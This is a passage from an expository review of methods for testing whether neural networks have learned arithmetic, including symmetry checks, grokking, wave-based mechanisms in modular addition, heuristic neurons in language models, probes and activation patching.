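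Even the best networks had such a limit. The base-24 network was 99.7% accurate, but it was always wrong when the calculation needed 11 or more climbs. Only about 1 in 1,000 odd numbers need that many, so the failure barely affects accuracy on a random test set.

A more balanced training set solved this problem for gcds, but not here. When Charton and Narayanan made climbing loops of each length from 1 to 16 steps equally common, accuracy in odd bases fell to about 1% or less, and most networks with even bases also did worse. Rarity in training therefore does not by itself explain why a network fails on a group.

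They also trained separate networks to output only the two loop lengths. With odd bases, these networks always output (1, 1) and scored 25%, although most odd-base networks trained on the whole step could distinguish several lengths. One network's failure to learn a skill in isolation therefore doesn't show that another network lacks it.

### Wrong answers with correct parts

An answer with several parts can be wrong as a whole but mostly correct. Charton found this in a transformer that had to output the five eigenvalues and five eigenvectors of a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix only scales it, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvectors had to have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. The network solved 92.0% of the problems to within 5%, but its eigenvalues were within 1% in 99.9% of cases, so nearly all its wrong answers contained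 the correct eigenvalues. For 6 × 6 matrices, accuracy fell to 43%, but the eigenvalues were still right 99.6% of the time.

Most failures came from errors in the angles. At least one angle was off by more than 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees) in 90% of failures, compared with 0.5% of successes. Charton could correctly classify 99.3% of predictions as successes or failures using a single number, which equals 1 when the predicted eigenvectors are exactly at right angles and have length 1. The number is calculated from the predicted eigenvectors, so this check doesn't require the correct answer.

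Charton concludes that the network had learned deep mathematical properties of the problem, but the evidence is stronger for some properties than for others. All the eigenvectors in the training answers had length 1, so a network could learn to output vectors of that length by imitating the form of the answers. The eigenvectors of a different matrix would also have length 1. Eigenvalues vary from matrix to matrix, so getting them right shows that the network used the input. But every training answer included the eigenvalues too, so the network had learned one part of its assigned task better than another, without having to discover anything new.

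The choice of score can also create apparent errors. In another experiment, a transformer had to find the inverse of a matrix, which gives the identity matrix when multiplied by the original. Accuracy was 89.0% when Charton checked this product, but 98.2% when he compared the predicted inverse directly with the true one. Most of the predictions that failed the product check were close to the true inverse, but failed because some matrices greatly magnify small errors.

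### Checks that need no answer key

A symmetry is a change to the input that has a known effect on the correct answer. The experimenter can compare the network's answers before and after the change without knowing which answer is correct. If f(a, b) is the network's answer to a + b modulo 97, three such checks are:

- Swapping the operands (commutativity): f(a, b) = f(b, a)
- Regrouping (associativity): f(f(a, b), c) = f(a, f(b, c))
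- Doubling every number: f(2a, 2b) = 2f(a, b), with all numbers taken modulo 97

A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong. If the network gives different answers to a pair and its mirror in 10% of cases, at least 5% of its answers to those problems must be wrong. But passing doesn't prove that any answer is right:

| Function | Swapping | Regrouping | Doubling | Correct sums |
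|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1.0% |
| The larger number | Pass | Pass | Fail | 2.1% |
| a + b + 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0% |
| a + b, but a if both numbers are equal | Pass | Fail | Pass | 99.0% |
| A stored table of all 9,409 sums | Pass | Pass | Pass | 100% |

A network that always answers 0 passes all three checks, and so does a complete lookup table. Passing these symmetry checks is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to show that a network has learned the intended rule.

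Regrouping can reveal errors that swapping misses, because it uses the network's answers as new inputs. Quus, the function that Barman and colleagues discuss, passes the swapping check even though it gives 5 whenever either input is 57 or more. But it fails when 30, 30 and 1 are regrouped, since (30 + 30) + 1 gives 60 and then 5, while 30 + (30 + 1) gives 31 and then 61. All three starting numbers are below 57, but the first grouping uses 60 as an input.

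A network's design can also guarantee that it passes a symmetry check. For example, a network that begins by adding the vectors for its two input numbers passes the swapping check even before training. A simple control is to run the check on an untrained copy. If that copy also passes, the result is not evidence of learning. Reports of a symmetry check should also include the network's accuracy and how many different answers it gave, which would show whether it always gave the same one.

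### Commutativity during grokking

Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113 and checked during training whether it gave a + b and b + a the same answer. It did not do so reliably, even on the training pairs, until it grokked. They found this surprising because commutativity seems easier to learn than addition.

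The result is less surprising if the network had memorised each ordered pair separately. Only about 30% of the training pairs would have had their mirrors in the training set, so the network would have had no stored answer for the other mirrors. But Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's transformers treated most mirrored pairs alike long before they learned to add, so commutativity does not always rise late in grokking.

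Tan and Huang then added random noise to the input vectors during training. The network passed the swapping check on its training pairs soon after reaching 100% training accuracy, and it generalised earlier. Penalising it for giving different outputs for a + b and b + a worked even better.

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, extended this approach to six modular operations, distances in networks of points, and comparisons such as "older than". For distances, they checked that the parts of a shortest path add up to the whole. For comparisons, they checked that if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C. They compared the probabilities the network gave to all possible answers, which can reveal gradual progress before the top answer changes.

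Hwang and Park describe three stages, in which the network first memorises its examples, then acquires the symmetries, and finally arranges its internal values in a regular geometric pattern. Test accuracy rose during the second stage. Across 20 runs per task, a run reached perfect test accuracy if its symmetry violations fell below a certain level and not otherwise, though the boundary was not completely sharp. Penalising violations made the networks generalise sooner, up to about 100 times sooner when they were trained without weight decay.

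They conclude that symmetry drives generalisation. The threshold alone is weak evidence for this, because any network that learns to add correctly must also satisfy the symmetries. The training experiments are stronger evidence that symmetry can help, but the penalty also gives the network information about missing table entries. If the network has learned that 12 + 90 = 5, a penalty for breaking commutativity pushes it towards the same answer for 90 + 12.

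Associativity provides much more information. Suppose a network can add 1 to any number. Then a + 2 = a + (1 + 1) = (a + 1) + 1, which determines the answers for adding 2, and repeating this step determines the whole table. Faster learning with this penalty therefore doesn't show that ordinary training works through symmetry. For commutativity, a useful control would add the mirrored pairs and their answers to the training set instead of using the penalty.

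### Looking for wider structure

Addition modulo 100 is a group, a set with an operation that obeys a few basic laws. Another is the set of all rearrangements of five objects, where the operation is doing one rearrangement after another. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) asked whether networks trained only to predict the results of such operations also learn wider facts about the group. They tested commutativity, the identity element (the one that changes nothing, such as 0 in addition) and subgroups (smaller groups inside the larger one, such as the even numbers in addition modulo 100).

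| Check | Evidence of learning? |
|---|---|
| Same answer after swapping operands | Yes |
| Same answer after swapping, with an element absent from training | Yes, but weak |
| Higher accuracy on problems with the identity | No |
| Correct use of the identity with an unseen element | No |
| Higher accuracy within a subgroup | No |
| Subgroup membership readable from internal values | Sometimes |

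In the first few epochs, networks passed the swapping check because they gave nearly every problem the same wrong answer. Kvinge and colleagues therefore used a control called equal value consistency, which measures how often a network gives matching answers to any two problems with the same correct answer, such as 20 + 30 and 10 + 40. As the networks stopped giving a constant answer, both measures fell, but agreement on swapped pairs fell less and recovered sooner. This suggests that the networks treated swapped problems as related in some way beyond having the same answer.

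Agreement after swapping the two numbers is weaker evidence for transformers than for the other networks in the study. Apart from the position encoding, a transformer uses the same vector for a number in either position, so its two inputs are already similar. The fully connected networks had separate inputs for the first and second numbers. With an element that never appeared in training, agreement fell early and did not recover, but it stayed above chance, which the shared vectors could also explain.

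The failures on the identity are also hard to interpret. As with a missing row of the addition table, a network can't be expected to know that g + 0 = g if it has never received g as an input. For elements the network had seen in training, accuracy on problems with the identity followed overall accuracy. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that a special rule for the identity would help little, since it applies to only 199 of the 10,000 problems in addition modulo 100, whereas commutativity applies to all of them.

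### Swapping and relabelling in language models

*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models from 2024 and 2025, all much weaker than current ones. In up to 20% of pairs, a model got A + B right but B + A wrong, or the reverse. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a sign of pattern matching, but random slips would have a similar effect. If a model gets each sum right with probability p, independently of the reversed sum, it will get exactly one of the two right in 2p(1 − p) of pairs. For p = 89%, that is about 20%. Only a rate above this baseline suggests that the order itself matters.

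Very inaccurate models can seem to do well on this measure. When Yan and colleagues replaced the digits with other symbols, violations by one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fell from 3,232 to 49 out of 50,000 pairs. None of the models got more than about 7.5% of the relabelled sums right, so there were few pairs with even one correct answer.

Relabelling reduced accuracy much more than swapping did. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 99.81% with ordinary digits to 7.51% with new symbols. Addition doesn't depend on which symbols stand for the digits, but solving a relabelled problem also requires translating them. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, gave four models a table of new symbols with each sum. In some problems, the symbols were words that together formed a question, such as one about the capital of France. OpenAI's o1 sometimes answered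 the question instead of adding. This shows that the wording distracted the model, but it isn't evidence about the model's ability to add. An experimenter can separate these causes of error by testing translation alone and by using meaningless symbols.

Arbitrary relabelling is usually uninformative for a small network that represents each number as an abstract symbol. If the experimenter renames the symbols after training, the network has had no chance to learn the new names. Renaming them before training is equivalent to shuffling the random starting vectors, so the network should learn just as well. The doubling check avoids both problems because it uses symbols the network was trained on and preserves the structure of the addition table.

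Relabelling is also a fair test when the network must learn the meanings of its symbols from examples in each problem. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports such a test with words that stand for colours and for rules about arranging them. The network's accuracy depended on which word stood for which colour, although this makes no difference to the rule. On one type of instruction, accuracy was at most 70% with the examples in a fixed order and 86% with them shuffled.

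## Looking for the rule inside the network

The tests so far use only a network's answers, so each gives evidence only about the kinds of input it includes. An experimenter who knows how a network calculates can work out what it would do with inputs that no test has covered. Inspection can also distinguish two networks that give identical answers, such as one that adds modulo 97 and one that stores all 9,409 sums. But a wrong or incomplete account of the calculation can lead to wrong conclusions, and complete accounts are rare. The best-known is of a small transformer trained on modular addition.

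### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 after training on 30% of the table. They found that the network turns the numbers into angles and adds the angles. For one frequency k, a whole number from 1 to 56, the method has three steps:

1. The network represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle A = 360° × ka/113, and b by the cosine and sine of the matching angle B.
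2. It combines these four values into the cosine and sine of A + B, following the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. It gives each possible answer c, with angle C, the score cos(A + B − C). The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.

Taking the remainder needs no separate step, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through k full circles, which brings it back to the same place.

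The sum 3 + 4 modulo 5 is small enough to work by hand. With k = 1, each unit is 72°, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The identities give

cos(A + B) = (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

sin(A + B) = (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

These are the cosine and sine of 144°, and the scores are:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
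|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score belongs to 2, which is correct.

With modulus 113, a single frequency would barely separate the correct answer, which would score 1, from the best wrong answer, which would score 0.998. The network instead adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak together only at the correct answer. If the five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, while the number just above it scores 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97, or about −2.

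### Evidence for the account

Nanda and colleagues looked for these waves throughout the network. Of the 512 neurons in its hidden layer, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency. The researchers also replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosine waves, in which only the five weights could be adjusted. This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the original scores and had a lower test loss than the network.

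They then removed parts of the calculation, a method called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving every answer the same probability.

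Inspecting the network ruled out a stored table, because there is no reason to expect such a table to consist of five waves. Inspection was not needed to predict untested sums, since the researchers could test all 12,769 pairs directly. If the account is right, the network also cannot add modulo any other number, because its angles depend on 113.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing the five frequencies allowed Nanda and colleagues to go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how far the method had developed. They used two measures:

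- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the output scores except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five frequencies. It is low if those waves are enough to give the right answers.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only those waves. It is low if the network can answer its training pairs without them, as it could if it had memorised them.

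Training fell into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the long second phase, the network gradually came to depend on the waves, even for pairs it had already memorised, although the training and test losses hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only in the third phase, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers.

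Both measures rely on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Before a network generalises, an experimenter doesn't know which frequencies it will use, if any. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

### The share of activity that depends on the sum

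Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a measure that requires knowing the rule but not the frequencies. They recorded each hidden neuron's activity for every pair (a, b) and measured how much of its variation depends only on a + b. To do this, they replaced each activity with the average over all pairs that have the same sum, then divided the variation of these averaged values by the original variation. For the whole layer, they averaged the neurons' results, weighting each neuron by how much its activity varies.

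Three imaginary neurons for addition modulo 31 show how the measure behaves:

| The neuron is active for | Share that depends on the sum |
|---|---|
| Every pair with a = 0 | 0 |
| The single pair (0, 0) | 1/32, or about 0.03 |
| Every pair whose sum is 0 | 1 |

For modulus p, a neuron that responds to one memorised pair scores 1/(p + 1), which is also the expected score of a random pattern.

In the 20 runs for modulus 31, the share rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 while held-out accuracy rose from zero to over 90%. The network can be this accurate with a share of only 0.12 because the output layer can ignore activity that doesn't help. In a transformer, the share in the values just before the output layer rose by about 0.8. The change during training is therefore more informative than the level, and levels can't be compared across designs.

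The second measure tests whether the network's features are already good enough for generalisation. The experimenter freezes the features and fits a new output layer to them by ridge regression. This fit must use only the training pairs, because a layer fitted on held-out answers could learn the rule from them. The refitted layer generalised before the network in the modulus 31 runs but lagged behind it in the transformers.

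Kumar and Sankaranarayanan traced the lag to the fitting method, which weighted all 56 frequencies of the answer equally, although the transformer's features carried only 7 to 13 of them. When they restricted the refitted layer to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data, it generalised before the network did in all ten runs. The network's own outputs, restricted to the same frequencies, also generalised earlier than the unrestricted outputs, by about the same margin. The restriction had apparently removed memorised answers that were hiding the rule.

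A poor refit may be due to the fitting method. A good one could also come from the method's bias toward simple solutions, so the experimenter should fit the same kind of layer to an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

### Many narrow heuristics in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, so we have less reason to expect them to use one simple method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all much weaker than current models. Each problem applied one of the four basic operations to two whole numbers. Both numbers and the answer had to be single tokens, so in Llama3-8B none could exceed 1,000.

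To find the parts that matter, the researchers replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads carry the numbers to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it.

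Most of these neurons follow a narrow heuristic. For example, one is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal operands. Several heuristics together can give an answer that no single one can. For 226 − 68, a result between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 must be 158, 168 or 178. If a third heuristic puts the result below 165, only 158 is left.

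Two ablation experiments tested this account:

| Neurons removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| All neurons of one heuristic type | Accuracy on the problems it applies to fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and by less on other problems |
| 25 per layer, chosen to match each problem (Pythia-6.9B) | Accuracy fell almost to zero, much further than after removing random important neurons |

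The first drop is only partial because other heuristics still favour the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They also looked through checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B for a different method used earlier in training and found none. Heuristics already accounted for most of the model's accuracy at the earliest checkpoint where it did arithmetic well.

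The researchers classified 91% of the important neurons, but they wrote the list of heuristics after looking at the neurons. The figure would be more informative with a count of how many neurons with no role in arithmetic also match a heuristic on the list.

### Waves and stages

Later studies found more structure. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They call this shape a helix, and a number's position on it takes only nine values to describe, one for the line and two for each circle.

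To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the internal values for that number with values calculated from the helix for the right one. The table shows how far different replacements raised the output score of the right answer:

| Replacement | a + b | 1.5 × a |
|---|---|---|
| Actual values from the right problem | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Helix, nine values | 7.21 | 5.16 |
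| The nine directions in which the actual values vary most | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial in a with nine terms | 3.09 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix recovered most of the effect of the actual values. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not, so the result isn't just due to the shape being flexible enough to fit anything. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation, so it probably isn't the whole representation.

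Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by rotation, as the modular network does. They showed that the helices for a and b reach the last position and that a helix for a + b appears there, but they could not isolate the step that turns the first two into the third. The helix for a + b also had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

Yan's *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a sequence of stages in how Llama-3-8B-Instruct adds numbers. It uses probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a network's internal values. Probes could detect the form of the problem by about layer 14 of 32, carries by layer 19, and the separate digits of the answer after about layer 28. The correct answer first became the model's top choice between layers 23 and 31.

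The order of the stages is not certain. Probes could also identify the sum by layer 19, before they could identify its digits, but Yan trained the sum probes on narrow ranges, such as 500 to 509, in which only the last digit varies. The sum probes also had more training examples than the digit probes, which can let a probe succeed at an earlier layer.

### Do the accounts conflict?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by first computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. The same 28 feed-forward neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's total, take part in adding numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other feed-forward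 neurons left it at 86%.

The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to an arrow whose angle represents the sum. The sum for "four hours after 18:00" is 22, so the group with period 5 points to 2. The two neurons with period 2 separate odd sums from even ones. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers.

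The heuristic and wave accounts may largely describe the same neurons. A neuron with period 10 that is active for results ending in 8 matches a heuristic about remainders. A neuron with period 100 is active over a long stretch of numbers, so it can look like a heuristic about ranges.

The accounts differ more on how the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of clues, whereas Feucht and colleagues found groups of neurons that jointly compute the sum for each period. The difference may come partly from the tasks. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, mostly with small sums. Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it. A model could use coordinated groups of neurons for addition and still rely on a looser collection of clues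 for multiplication.

Neither account describes a model that looks up memorised answers to whole problems or one that adds column by column, a method that would work for numbers of any length. Waves with these six periods repeat after 100, so on their own they can't distinguish 14 from 114. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal values for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14. They suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds because sums of months never need them.

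### What a probe can miss

The months example also shows how a probe can mislead. A probe can easily find that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle, but the model doesn't use this circle to add. At the position where the model produces its answer, the circle appears only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18. Because small networks do use circles to add modulo 113, a researcher who saw only the probe's result could wrongly conclude that Llama adds six months by moving six places round the circle.

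Yan acknowledges that probes show only what can be read from a model's internal values, not what the model uses. For example, whether two numbers produce a carry depends on their digits, so a carry probe may be able to compute the carry from information about the digits even if the model never uses one.

Finding waves also doesn't settle which method a network uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method with the identities the "Clock" and discuss a rival, the "Pizza", which other researchers found in some small transformers. It goes through an angle halfway between the two numbers. The average of two cosines is

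(cos A + cos B)/2 = cos((A − B)/2) × cos((A + B)/2)

The second factor depends on the sum, and a network can turn it into the full wave in a + b. The first factor depends on the difference between the numbers and is close to zero for some pairs, which makes their signal weak. Both methods produce waves and can give correct answers for the whole table.

Someone who searches only for the expected structure can also miss a different one, or find the expected one by chance. Any list of numbers has some component at every frequency, so *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) counts a frequency as present only if it is more than twice as strong as a no-structure baseline. A low score on the expected measure isn't conclusive either. Manning-Coe and colleagues trained networks on modular addition with stronger weight decay and could delete 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy, even though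 the measure of how closely the neurons follow single waves had fallen nearly tenfold.

It helps to compare several explanations. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for a task in which a model compares two quantities. It measures how well the correct rule and various heuristics each predict the model's answers and its response to changes in its internal values. The model may still use a method that isn't among the candidates, but the comparison can show whether any of the heuristics predicts its behaviour better than the correct rule does.

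### Removing and replacing internal values

Interventions are stronger evidence than probes because they test whether a change inside the network changes its answers. Tao and colleagues' removal of attention links and Liu and Lu's filtering of networks trained on false answers were interventions of this kind. An experimenter can ask two questions about a proposed mechanism:

| Intervention | Question | Expected result if the account is right |
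|---|---|---|
| Remove only the mechanism | Is it necessary? | The correct answers disappear |
| Remove everything else | Is it sufficient? | The correct answers remain |

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports tests of sufficiency and necessity for small networks trained on modular arithmetic, using all p² input pairs. The networks could still solve the task with only the average activity and five wave components, and the components were also necessary for the solution. Testing every pair matters because a mechanism that works for most pairs may fail for the rest.

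Removing neurons can make them seem more or less important than they are. Deleting random neurons may also ruin the answers, so the control should remove the same number of random neurons from the same layers. Setting activity to zero can put a network in a state that never occurs naturally, so researchers often use the average activity over many problems instead. If several mechanisms support the same answer, removing one may have little effect even though the network normally uses it.

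Substitution, also called activation patching, allows a more precise prediction. The experimenter predicts the answer a model will give when internal values from one problem are copied into another. If the proposed mechanism carries the sum, values from "six months after August" should make the model answer 14 in an addition problem. The model gave either the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 more than 60% of the time, and it never gave a month. Merely disrupting the network would be unlikely to produce this result.

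The same test can show where an error occurs. For month questions that the model had answered incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the transferred values still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month, so its answers alone would have made it seem unable to add.

Where the experimenter makes the substitution also matters. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as equations, word problems and computer code. They identified neurons that were important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run to the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while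 copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

They conclude that the formats share one circuit and that failures come from its state. However, they copied activity from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could read the answer from layer 19, so some of the copied neurons may have carried the finished answer. Copying that answer could correct a failure whatever its cause. Copying only from layers before a probe can find the answer would better test whether the formats share a calculation.

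Substitution can also require unnatural values. Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times their normal size to steer answers by changing the waves alone. They take this to mean that the waves alone may not fully control the later layers. The answers moved in a direction that supports their account, but the need for such large waves shows that it is incomplete.

All these studies of language models mainly used problems the model had solved, so they describe how it succeeds within a certain range, and its method may differ elsewhere. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, compared 64 kinds of addition in Google's Gemma-2-2b, one for each combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits. The important attention heads differed between sums with operands of equal length, sums with a one-digit operand and the rest. Sun and colleagues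 interpret this as a change of algorithm. But they compared only attention heads, which in the other models mainly carry the numbers to the neurons that add them, so the change may be in how the model finds the digits. Either way, a mechanism found in two-digit sums is weak evidence about eight-digit sums until the experimenter has repeated the interventions on them.
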